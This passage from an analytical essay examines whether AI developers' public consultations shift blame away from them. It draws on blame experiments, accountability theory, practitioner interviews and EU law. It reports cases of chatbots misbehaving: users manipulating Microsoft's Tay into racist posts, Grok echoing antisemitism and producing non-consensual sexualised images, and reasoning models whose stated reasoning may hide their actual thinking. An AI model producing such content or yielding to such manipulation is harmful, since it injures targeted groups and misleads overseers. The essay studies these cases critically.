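A later thesis from Hamburg, *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, could not replicate the extra punishment for decisive voters. Recipients in that experiment punished voters according to how unkind their decisions were. This fits better with what most people would say on reflection, but given both results, it is unclear whether being decisive attracts blame. Both are also weak evidence about a survey of a thousand people, in which nobody votes last and the people affected can't see who voted for what.

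### Whether consultation makes a decision seem legitimate

Consulting the public might also make people more willing to accept a developer's decision. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested this for governments in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, an online survey experiment in Belgium. Compared with an ordinary decision by elected representatives, using a mini-public tended to raise political support if the government fully adopted its recommendations. If the government did not adopt them, support was lower than if it had not used a mini-public.

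If the same is true of companies, a developer that consults the public and then rejects its recommendation may lose more goodwill than one that never asks. This could have happened to OpenAI when it refused, for good reasons, to allow the tailored political messages that many of its participants favoured. A developer might also be tempted to adopt a bad recommendation to avoid the backlash. In both cases, public support would be a poor guide to whether the developer had acted responsibly.

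Explaining a decision may soften the disappointment. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compared versions of an AI-assisted group decision that differed in whether participants could express their views and see how others had voted. Those who could do neither described the process as hollow. Across the versions, people's willingness to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. There were exceptions, including one participant who admitted to trusting the process when a proposal passed and questioning its legitimacy when it failed.

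These people were commenting on a process they had taken part in, and most people a chatbot affects will never have done anything similar. People can also accept a decision without excusing whoever made it.

*Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) studied a process closer to the ones AI developers run. Participants deliberated and voted on how a language model should analyse political videos. One participant wanted similar votes held periodically for ChatGPT, instead of leaving the company to decide alone. Participants who had a higher opinion of deliberative democracy also tended to trust AI companies more, with a correlation of 0.44. This doesn't show that voting increased their trust, because people who trust institutions in general may be more inclined to trust both.

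### Blame when an AI causes harm

Several recent studies have tested whom people blame when an AI system is involved. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each read two of four stories and divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the user, the AI system and the deployer (the company that offered the system to users). In one story, a scammer faked a kidnapping with a voice cloned from the victim's online videos.

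About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Jurors often moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

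The result shows how much jurors' division of blame can depend on the list of possible culprits. Adding the public to the list might reduce the percentage that jurors assign to the company, but it might equally reduce the victim's or the user's. Because the percentages had to add up to 100, jurors could not raise one party's percentage without lowering another's, so we can't tell from their answers whether they thought an added party's guilt made anyone else less guilty.

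*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when researchers added a developer to a story about a user and an AI, participants held the developer causally responsible and gave the user lower ratings. The drop was significant when the AI had a medium degree of agency. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. The paper concludes that adding a human actor affects only how people judge the other humans. If so, adding a thousand survey respondents might lower ratings of the developer. But a developer has far more influence over what an AI does than a survey respondent, so adding respondents may not have the same effect as adding a developer.

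People may assign blame according to who seems to be in control. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that how much people blamed developers depended on how much control they thought the developers had over the system's decision. A headline such as "Public writes the rules for new chatbot" could therefore lead people to blame the company less, even if it chose the questions and could reject the answers.

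None of these studies examined a company that had consulted the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI, with no other options. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) listed as an open question what conditions, if any, would lead people to shift blame away from developers. There may still be no experiment testing whether public input is such a condition.

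### A test of public input

Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Participants could read that a consultant used a chatbot to send frightening letters to 50,000 pensioners, and that the chatbot's rules allowed tailored political messages. The letters, the harm and the developer's knowledge of the risks would be the same for everyone, but participants would read one of five accounts of how the developer had arrived at the rule:

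- Its staff chose the rule without asking anyone.
- It surveyed 1,000 people, most of them wanted the rule, and it agreed.
- It surveyed 1,000 people, most of them opposed the rule, and it adopted the rule anyway.
- A citizens' assembly made a binding decision to adopt the rule.
- A panel of outside experts made a binding decision to adopt the rule.

The expert panel would let researchers tell whether any reduction in blame comes from involving the public or from involving anyone at all. With about 400 people reading each account, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, usually considered small, between any two accounts.

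Participants should rate the developer, the public and the consultant on separate scales, so that they can blame all three severely. They should also answer separate questions about who deserves blame, who owes the pensioners an explanation, who should pay them, and who should correct the chatbot, because someone might blame the assembly for the rule and still expect the developer to pay.

A laboratory version could use real money. One player would poll 20 others about a rule that costs a stranger money, and could ignore their answers. The stranger could then pay to punish the player and the people polled. Giving the stranger a separate budget for each would avoid the seven-point limit of the Zurich experiment.

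In either version, the researchers should ask for judgments twice. After the first ratings, they would tell participants who wrote the question, who could have overruled the answer and who could have withdrawn the product, then let them revise their ratings. Suppose a non-binding survey reduces the developer's blame from 80 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and it returns to 80 once people learn that the developer could have ignored the result. The survey would then have reduced blame only by making the developer's responsibility harder to see.

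## Public input used to deflect criticism

A company that wants to deflect criticism has a reason to publicise its survey but say little about how it used the results, because people who learn that it could have ignored the answers may blame it as much as before. A company with better motives can mislead people in the same way by accident.

### How consultation hides who decided

Suppose a developer has already decided to let political campaigns use its chatbot to write tailored messages. It shows 2,000 people a cheerful message, a sober one and an angry one, and asks which style the chatbot should use. Most choose the sober one. Although the developer has promised them nothing, it adopts that style and announces that 2,000 members of the public helped to write its rules on political content. A year later, a campaign consultant uses the chatbot to write frightening letters to 50,000 pensioners,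 all in a sober tone. When a reporter asks why the chatbot writes such letters, a spokeswoman replies that the company's rules reflect extensive public input.

Everything the company has said is true, but the participants never had a chance to object to tailored messages, because the company had decided on them before recruiting anyone and didn't ask about them. The reporter would need the original question, the terms on which the company asked it, and some record of the earlier decision to find this out. The company is as responsible as it was before the survey, but its responsibility is harder to see.

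A developer may ask the public a narrow question because it is easier to answer than a broad one, keep the final say so it can refuse cruel proposals, and publicize its survey to avoid looking secretive. Each step can be innocent, but together they let the developer take credit for listening and point to the public when a rule fails. Keeping the final say also lets a company look attentive without changing its plans. If participants make ten proposals and the company already planned to carry out six, it can adopt those six, reject the other four, and truthfully announce that it accepted most of what the public asked for.

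Critics use the term participation-washing for presenting consultation as shared power when participants have little or no influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against it with examples from other fields. International development agencies have relied on the "manufactured consent" of local communities, and planners have used public meetings to make unjust building projects look legitimate. Where cities require workshops before approving a project, these can become performances whose recommendations the experts ignore.

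Sloane and colleagues also worry about unacknowledged work, such as when web users label photos for an image-recognition system just to log in. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) includes both concerns in its summary of the term, describing a facade of inclusion that hides cheap or free labour and denies communities any real influence. Exaggerating participants' influence hides who made a decision, while underpaying them is a separate wrong that does not.

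### Research on blame avoidance

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A minister who closes a hospital in one town and opens one in another can expect more anger from the first town than gratitude from the second. Weaver's list of strategies includes keeping a dangerous choice off the agenda, passing it to someone else, and finding a scapegoat. The developer in the example kept dangerous choices off the agenda when it asked only about style, and its spokeswoman came close to passing the choice to someone else.

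Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), divided strategies for avoiding blame into three kinds. Officials can change how they present events, change who is formally in charge, or choose policies and procedures that expose them to less blame. A minister who lets an independent board decide which hospitals to close has changed who is in charge, but loses control of the decision. The players in Zurich who escaped most of their punishment by delegating an unfair choice also gave up control of it. A developer that runs an advisory survey keeps control of the decision, so it has changed only how the decision is presented.

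Wanting to avoid blame can do good, as when it makes pharmacists check their labels. This research explains why a company might be tempted to use public input to deflect blame, but it doesn't show that any AI developer has done so. Evidence about motives has to come from the companies and the people who work for them.

### What practitioners wanted and what stopped them

Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023 for *Going public* (2023). The interviewees generally thought well of public participation. Several associated it with doing good in the world, a company's legitimacy or accountability. One said that companies building a technology to solve people's problems have an obligation to hear from people of different backgrounds. Some also thought it was good business, because a product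 that meets people's needs makes more money.

Practitioners described several obstacles to public participation. It takes time and money, and its benefits are hard to measure. Nobody was clearly in charge of it, so one team might not know what another had tried, and companies did not reward the people who took it on. Practitioners worried about exploiting participants, particularly those from marginalised groups. They also saw little reason to publish their work, and publishing could expose commercial secrets or damage the company's reputation. It was hard to ask useful questions about general-purpose models because people can use them for almost anything.

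Groves and colleagues concluded that the resulting projects were piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide. One practitioner, whose company had funded a project well, remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. The same person said a company could talk to some Black people, hear that they thought a product was fine, and congratulate itself on being fair.

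Nobody has to falsify anything to get a different answer. Suppose 45% of the public would allow tailored messages, and a company asks a panel of 25 people chosen at random. The chance that most of the panel will be in favour is about 31%. If the company holds three such panels, the chance that at least one of them will be in favour is:

1 − (1 − 0.31)³ ≈ 0.67

The company could then announce only the favourable panel's result, which would be misleading even though each panel had been honest.

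The interviews are better evidence of obstacles than of a plan to deceive. Most of the practitioners felt a strong responsibility to avoid tokenism, and two mentioned participation-washing by name. But they were not typical employees. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations, and many who accepted were already interested in the subject, so their colleagues may have cared less. The instruction to get a different answer is a serious allegation, but it comes from one person describing one project at an unnamed company.

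Groves and colleagues also placed the methods their interviewees mentioned on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They put surveys in the lowest part, which Arnstein called non-participation, and citizens' juries near the top. This ranking is a useful warning, but even a citizens' jury can deliberate for a month and have no effect if the organiser has promised nothing.

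### Whether practice has changed

Later evidence suggests that companies still mostly consult people to improve and sell products. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in its development. Similarly, 32% said it affected non-users, and 11% had involved any. Respondents were no more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it.

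The most common reason for involving outsiders, selected by 58% of respondents, was to understand their needs. Only 11% wanted to give affected people some agency, and only 14% wanted to increase public trust. If companies consulted people mainly to protect their reputations, the share citing public trust might be higher, though employees may not know or admit such a motive. Companies seem to neglect public input more often than they use it to deflect criticism.

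Some interviewees described pressure on the results. One said the aim was to "try and get the answers that we want". He had also identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and found that managers cared only about the possible damage to the company's reputation. The survey can't show whether the leading developers have improved since Groves and colleagues did their interviews, because it covered many kinds of AI work and the researchers recruited most respondents through a website for paid research participants.

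People sometimes get involved earlier in AI projects outside companies. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian settings. Participants most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or govern it, and less often helped develop or train the model. In the companies that Kallina and colleagues studied, outsiders mostly tested prototypes, when it was too late to ask whether anyone should build the product. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the civic projects, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions.

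Groves and colleagues found that labs had little incentive to publish their experiences with public consultation. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released detailed accounts of their exercises, but neither has given participants the final say.

### Microsoft's Tay

Companies can also blame members of the public who provoke a harmful answer. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young American adults, on Twitter. Users quickly got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, sometimes by telling it to repeat what they said. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

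In its first statement to reporters, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". It said it was making adjustments but did not say it had done anything wrong. A reader could reasonably have concluded that abusive users had corrupted a sound product.

Two days after the launch, the Microsoft executive Peter Lee published a fuller account, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He still described a coordinated attack, but said the attackers had exploited a vulnerability and Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" in not preparing for it. He apologised for the messages and accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

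The attack and the oversight were both real, and the users' malice did not excuse Microsoft, just as the consultant's does not excuse the developer. Microsoft's first statement mentioned only the attack, but Lee's account also mentioned the oversight, which let people ask who should have prevented it.

Lee's admission was fairly narrow. He took responsibility for failing to foresee a particular attack, but a critic might object to the earlier decision to let strangers on Twitter influence what a chatbot said in public. By 2016 it was well known that some of them would try to make it say something vile.

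Tay was not a public input exercise in the ordinary sense, because Microsoft had not asked a representative group which values the chatbot should follow. The users who attacked it were trying to embarrass the company or amuse themselves, so their messages were not evidence of what Americans wanted from a chatbot.

### Grok and the request for "divisive facts"

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more complicated case because Musk did ask for public input. On 21 June 2025 he invited users of X, his social network, to post "divisive facts" for training Grok. He wanted things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*). Users replied that second-hand smoke was not real and that Michelle Obama was a man. Axios reported that the suggestions also included Holocaust denial.

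This was not representative either. Anyone who saw Musk's post could reply, nobody checked whether the respondents resembled the wider public, and the request favoured people with a particular kind of opinion. Musk also asked for facts rather than values, but deciding to train a chatbot on facts chosen for being divisive is itself a choice of values.

On 8 July Grok began to praise Adolf Hitler and repeat antisemitic tropes in posts on X. Users provoked some of these posts. One asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with a supposed problem of hatred against white people, and Grok named Hitler. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated.

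xAI gave a longer explanation on 12 July, much of which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. The company said that late on 7 July it had changed some code that passed instructions to Grok, separate from the language model itself. The change accidentally added a set of old instructions, which stayed in place for 16 hours. xAI blamed three of them in particular. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Grok therefore tended to echo whatever extremism it found in a thread.

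xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports. It also said that it had deleted the instructions and added new checks. The apology was for what Grok had posted, and the explanation placed the main cause in the company's own code. In this respect xAI did better than Microsoft's first statement about Tay.

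Other parts of xAI's explanation drew attention to users. The company said it had switched Grok off because of "increased abusive usage" and that the old code had left Grok "susceptible" to users' posts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist, antisemitic posts* reports that historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok and called the company's explanations "easily falsified". Even if Musk was right that Grok was too easy to manipulate, that was a fault in a product xAI had built, instructed and connected to a network full of people who might exploit it.

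In its explanation, xAI did not mention Musk's request for divisive facts or say whether it had trained Grok on any of the replies. It also did not discuss a change to Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Nothing xAI said shows that the replies caused the July posts. xAI partly blamed users who were talking to Grok, not the people who had answered Musk. Those users had different reasons for what they wrote and a different kind of influence.

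A later dispute about Grok makes that difference clearer. In January 2026 users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. X's safety team warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* objected that this treated Grok as a neutral tool and put all the responsibility on users. Meanwhile, KEYT reported that an xAI employee had told a user the team was looking into tighter safeguards. By July xAI had sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as the first such case, and notes that plaintiffs suing xAI were arguing the opposite.

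Someone who knowingly asks for such an image bears serious blame, and a company may well be right to sue him, but the company may still be at fault for not stopping its product from making the image. A company has even less excuse for shifting blame to a member of the public who once answered a survey about a chatbot's rules, since she has done nothing comparable.

### The market-research criticism

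Some critics think that when AI labs ask for public input, they share no power and only learn what customers want. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, argues this in *Why Most Efforts Towards "Democratic AI" Fall Short*. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The institute says the programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good", because the results were only advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about which products to release.

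The institute also objects that OpenAI, by asking how systems like its own could improve democracy, assumed that people should use them for this purpose. It makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, in which participants could influence part of a model's training but had no say in the rest of its development.

The institute argues that participants in Anthropic's exercise had too little information, citing statements such as "AI should be more convenient" and that AI should "say when it doesn't know". The second is a sensible request that developers have worked hard to meet. A third example, "AI should be controlled and have limits", is useless for choosing between two answers, but its meaning is clear. Its supporters may have wanted a say in how much power AI has, but the exercise could only produce rules for how a chatbot responds.

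A car maker can reasonably ask 2,000 drivers which dashboard they prefer, but that doesn't make the drivers responsible if the brakes fail. If critics are right that AI labs' public input exercises are market research, the participants are not responsible for the models either. On this view, the harm comes from calling the research democratic and then using it to answer complaints. *Beyond the Façade* (van Geuns, 2025) makes this charge against AI governance generally, arguing that companies and governments use participation as a "buffer against accountability".

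### The case for the developers

The developers' exercises are less suited to deflecting criticism than ordinary market research, which companies usually keep secret. Anthropic and its partner released their data and code, and OpenAI published data from its survey and described proposals it had rejected. OpenAI also disclosed that many participants favoured tailored political messages and that it had overruled them. A company that only wanted to deflect criticism would have had good reason to withhold this, because the disclosure makes it hard to blame the public for the company's rule.

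A published record also lets outsiders check later claims. If OpenAI someday allowed tailored messages and said the public had demanded them, a journalist could point out that the company knew about the demand in 2025 but thought the danger was more important, and ask what had changed.

But a record doesn't help much if nobody can act on it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participation in AI governance has become very good at documenting what communities say without letting it limit what institutions do. The paper is mainly about government agencies, but a developer could also publish every answer it received and carry on as before. Readers would at least know it had done so, but whether anyone could make it stop would depend on the remedies available to them.

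A public input exercise can serve several purposes. An employee may organise a survey because she wants to know what people think, an executive may approve it because it will please regulators, and a press officer who had no part in it may use it to answer a complaint two years later. To show that a company intended to deflect criticism, critics therefore need evidence from the particular case, such as internal messages, abandoned surveys or a decision made before the consultation, and not just a general distrust of companies. It is easier to show that an exercise has obscured responsibility, because that can happen even if everyone involved meant well.

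### Signs of deflection

Outsiders who can't read a company's internal messages can still look at what it does. Van Geuns suggests asking whether participation shifted any authority or led to material changes, instead of counting how many people the company consulted.

A test of whether a company is using public input to deflect criticism is whether it said beforehand what it would do with an answer it disliked. One practitioner had to go back for a different answer, so the first evidently didn't count. If the company had published in advance its question, the number of panels and its grounds for refusing a result, it could not have tried again without anyone noticing.

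A company that is sharing a decision asks questions that let participants reject the option it prefers, including building the product at all. In Anthropic's exercise, the people who wanted AI to "be controlled and have limits" had no way to reject the decision to build the model. That doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to deflect criticism, but it does mean the company couldn't fairly cite the exercise to defend that decision.

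A company that reports results that embarrass it, as OpenAI did when it described the proposals it had rejected, is less likely to be using public input to deflect criticism. If the public always seems to want what the company was already planning, that suggests the opposite. The company's response to a warning that hasn't reached the newspapers would be stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely learn about this unless an employee talks. One employee told Kallina and colleagues that his managers worried only about bad press.

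When something goes wrong, a company that isn't deflecting names its own mistake along with anyone else's. Microsoft's first statement about Tay didn't do this, but Lee's account did. A company's explanation should also cover every decision that might have mattered, including the decision to ask the public. xAI named the instructions that had misled Grok but left out Musk's request for divisive facts. If xAI had said what it did with the replies, people could have judged whether the request contributed to what Grok posted 17 days later.

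## Holding the developer to account after the public has been asked

xAI voluntarily named the instructions that had misled Grok. A developer is accountable only if someone else can require it to explain itself and can act if that explanation is inadequate.

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For example, when a surgeon removes the wrong kidney, a medical board can ask her how it happened, decide whether she was negligent, and take away her licence. The forum can also be a parliament, an auditor or a court, and the consequences can be as informal as bad publicity.

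A developer can therefore be answerable to the pensioners who received the consultant's letters without being accountable to them, because they may have no way to get an explanation.

In a public input exercise, the company asks the questions and the public answers them, which is nearly the reverse of what Bovens describes. The public also gives its views before the company adopts a rule, while a forum judges what the company has already done. Bovens separates participation from accountability for a similar reason.

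Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises included some explanation. OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting tailored political messages, and Huang and colleagues explained how they counted the votes. But participants had no right to question either company. They judged sample answers or proposed principles, not the company's conduct, and they could not impose consequences. Anyone who disliked OpenAI's reasons could stop using ChatGPT, but they could have done that without the survey.

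A developer could design a better exercise by bringing the same participants back six months after release, showing them how people had used the model, letting them question the staff responsible, and publishing their verdict. If the developer also promised beforehand to suspend any rule the participants condemned, the exercise would include every element of Bovens's definition.

### What developers say about their own responsibility

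Anthropic and OpenAI do not claim that the public is in charge of their models' values. Claude's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. It says Claude should give weight to instructions from three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Claude should also consider the interests of other people, such as the pensioners, but they are not principals. If the principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Outside factors can influence those processes, and the constitution gives the example of regulation that Anthropic must comply with.

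Anthropic also writes, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." The sentence comes from a passage about competition, lack of time and immature science, which concedes that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously. It mainly concerns how Anthropic treats Claude, not public input. Still, if pressure from rivals doesn't relieve Anthropic of responsibility, it is hard to see how advice from a survey could, since the company can ignore a survey much more easily than it can ignore its rivals.

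Accepting responsibility doesn't make a company accountable, because the company can still refuse to answer questions. Askell and colleagues provide a good test of accountability in the constitution, where they want Claude to consider whether people who seek power are subject to real checks, such as elections, courts, a free press and institutional oversight. Anthropic has to deal with courts and journalists, but the public does not elect its directors, and a survey does not add another check.

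OpenAI also keeps the main decisions for itself. According to Newsroom America, other businesses direct their own applications within the boundaries OpenAI sets, and users direct the model's work within the limits that both set. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was investing in public feedback "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but that would take much more than an advisory survey. OpenAI also described the Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to criticise its approach, which is a more realistic account of what outsiders can do at present.

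In a passage of its October 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its models that they may help a user reflect before she sends an angry email. But they must not treat their own prediction of what she would decide after reflecting as a decision she has already made. A company that surveys a thousand people may learn what the public would probably choose, but it should be just as careful not to treat that as a choice the public has already made.

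Anthropic consulted far more people in 2026 than it had in 2023. It reports asking 52,000 Americans about their biggest hopes and concerns, and surveying 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. It had Claude sort the users' answers by what each person most wanted from AI. For 18.8% this was "professional excellence", which included handing over routine tasks to make time for more meaningful work. This is useful to know, but a doctor who wants help with her messages has not said whether the chatbot should write campaign letters, so Anthropic could not fairly cite her answer to defend a rule on political persuasion.

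The American survey gives the company even less basis for shifting responsibility to the public. Anthropic (2026) reports that only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide on their own how AI is developed and used. Its summary of the results also reports that Americans want accountability from the companies building AI. A developer that invoked these respondents to avoid answering for its model would be acting against their stated wishes.

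Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, describes the company's talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the talks "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests, but it does not commit to acting on them.

In one of the talks, scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic's staff then applied the idea by giving Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments, and Claude often used the tool just before taking an important action. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests, although the staff don't yet know whether the reminder or the pause caused the drop. The scholars deserve some credit for the idea. But Anthropic decided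 to try it, ran the tests, and will decide whether to rely on it, so Anthropic would be accountable if the tool failed.

When Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, which is meant to share what the company learns about AI's effects, it asked how society would "help companies determine what the appropriate values are". In this wording, companies decide on the values with society's help.

### Challenging a rule after release

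If a developer keeps the final say, people need a way to challenge its decisions. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) calls this public contestability, which means that people outside a company can collectively dispute its decisions and the company has to respond. The philosopher Philip Pettit had argued for something similar in government, where citizens can use courts and ombudsmen to challenge decisions that don't serve the public interest.

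The argument for a later right to object starts from the fact that people disagree about what the public interest requires, and that the answer changes as people find new uses for a model. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot consult everyone the chatbot will affect, because nobody yet knows who they are. A landlord might turn away a tenant in 2028 because a chatbot guessed that she was ill, and she would have had no reason to answer a survey in 2026. An apparent consensus can also hide the views of people the company left out of its consultation. A right to object later gives these people another chance to be heard, and the prospect of objections gives the company a reason to be careful from the start.

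Cohen and Suzor identify three conditions for contestability, and the pensioners' case shows why each is necessary. People must be able to organise, because 500 pensioners who compare their letters can see a campaign that a pensioner with one alarming letter may miss. Power must be divided, so that the team that wrote the rule doesn't also judge the complaint. People also need information from sources other than the company, or they will never learn that a chatbot wrote the letters.

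Companies could provide some of this themselves, for example by paying for an independent complaints body, but Cohen and Suzor think other parts would need legislation. They also accept that some protest will always happen outside official channels. In San Francisco, for instance, activists stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

One objection is that complaints come from people with time, money and a grievance. A political party could pay lawyers to file thousands of complaints until a chatbot treated its candidates more kindly, while a cleaner with two jobs would file none. A random survey gives the cleaner the same chance of being heard as the party's lawyer. Cohen and Suzor recognise that organising is expensive, and they want contestation as well as participation and deliberation.

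Combining surveys with complaints makes sense because a survey can show what ordinary people think about a rule before it causes them any trouble, and complaints can show what trouble it causes. To limit the influence of organised groups, a complaint could trigger an independent review instead of an automatic change, and the reviewers could count the people harmed rather than the complaints received.

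A published constitution makes it easier to frame a complaint, as Carlsmith (2026) points out in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. Joe Carlsmith helped write Claude's constitution but gave the talk in a personal capacity. When a company publishes the behaviour it intends, outsiders can tell "what's a bug and what's a feature". Without the document, the company could call any embarrassing behaviour a bug. If the document allows letters like the consultant's, the pensioners can attack the rule. If it forbids such letters, the pensioners can ask why the training failed and why nobody noticed.

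Publication has limits. Carlsmith thinks a constitution should ideally cover all of a company's models, including those it uses only internally, but Claude's covers only the mainline ones. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* begins with how and when Anthropic will amend the document, which matters to anyone who has won an argument for changing a rule. A developer can also explain why it chose a rule more easily than why a model broke it. Lawfare points out that Anthropic's researchers describe the strategies their models learn as inscrutable, and warn that what reasoning models write out doesn't always reveal their actual thinking. This is a reason to demand records of tests and incidents as well as a statement of intentions.

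### Participation that stops at launch

Consultation often ends around the time people begin to have complaints. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an opinion article on the OECD's website, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, most of which only consulted particular communities on narrow details. The article also draws on its author's fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, where even highly participatory processes often ended once a system was launched, and control returned to whoever had built or commissioned it.

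AI systems keep changing after the public has been consulted. Suppose 300 villagers help design and then approve a chatbot that gives advice about crops. Over the next two years, its developer retrains it four times and extends it to loans. The villagers have not approved the advice it now gives or its use in lending, but the developer can still say that it consulted the community. According to the article, this kind of claim can come to justify a system over which the community no longer has any authority.

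In Malawi, the author's team at New York University and its local partners are trying to avoid this with a voice system for reporting crises. They plan for community councils to oversee the system's data, updates and deployment for as long as it operates. According to the article, travel, translation and pay for the councils cost more than typical development budgets allow, and a council may take too long to decide in an emergency. It is also easier to find the right council for this system than for a chatbot with users in 159 countries. A chatbot's developer could still keep a standing panel for each of its most contested rules, and that would cost little compared with training a model.

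### How the law treats an appeal to public values

The law sometimes makes public opinion part of the test for wrongdoing. Under a 1973 US Supreme Court decision, whether a book is obscene depends partly on how the average person would see it by the standards of the community. The court later held that a book's serious literary or scientific value does not depend on whether most people recognise it. A publisher on trial might offer a survey as evidence of the community's standards, but the jury decides what those standards are, and the publisher still has to answer for the book.

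The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as tools meant to influence votes, but it did not propose postponing these duties.

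For the most part, the Act only encourages stakeholder involvement, through voluntary codes of conduct, although the OECD article describes it as a requirement. A provider that has consulted the public still has all its other duties. The Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour, if this is likely to cause significant harm. Lawyers could argue about whether the letters to pensioners caused such harm, but the fact that most people in a survey had wanted to allow the letters would be no defence.

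Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models, bring in outside evaluators, disclose incidents and be accountable to the government. This would create the kind of forum Bovens describes, which can impose consequences. But the proposal is about catastrophic risks, so it would do little for someone who objects to a chatbot's rules on sex or campaign letters.

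### Compensation under the EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

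The recitals of the directive, which explain its purpose, call for an objective analysis of the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. That can differ from what people want, so a developer can't show that a rule meets this standard just by showing that it is popular. Most drivers might prefer a car that doesn't beep when they leave their seat belts off, but they are still entitled to brakes that work. A survey might be evidence of how much danger people accept, but only if they understood the danger.

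Two other provisions make it harder for a company to pass the cost to others. Its liability to the victim is not reduced because somebody else's act also contributed to the damage, although it may be reduced if the victim was at fault. The company also can't exclude its liability by contract, including in its terms of service. It does have a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, so a law ordering developers to adopt a rule could protect them in a way that a public survey could not.

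The directive leaves many people without a claim. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. The pensioners who changed their votes and the woman with cancer whom a landlord turned away would have to rely on other laws.

Whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective is also unsettled. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A reader had a toxic skin reaction after following its printed tip to put grated horseradish on her feet for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. According to the new directive's recitals, information is still not a product. A developer will probably argue that a chatbot's answers are information, like the horseradish tip, while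 an injured user will probably argue that they come from defective software.

### Emergency research in the United States

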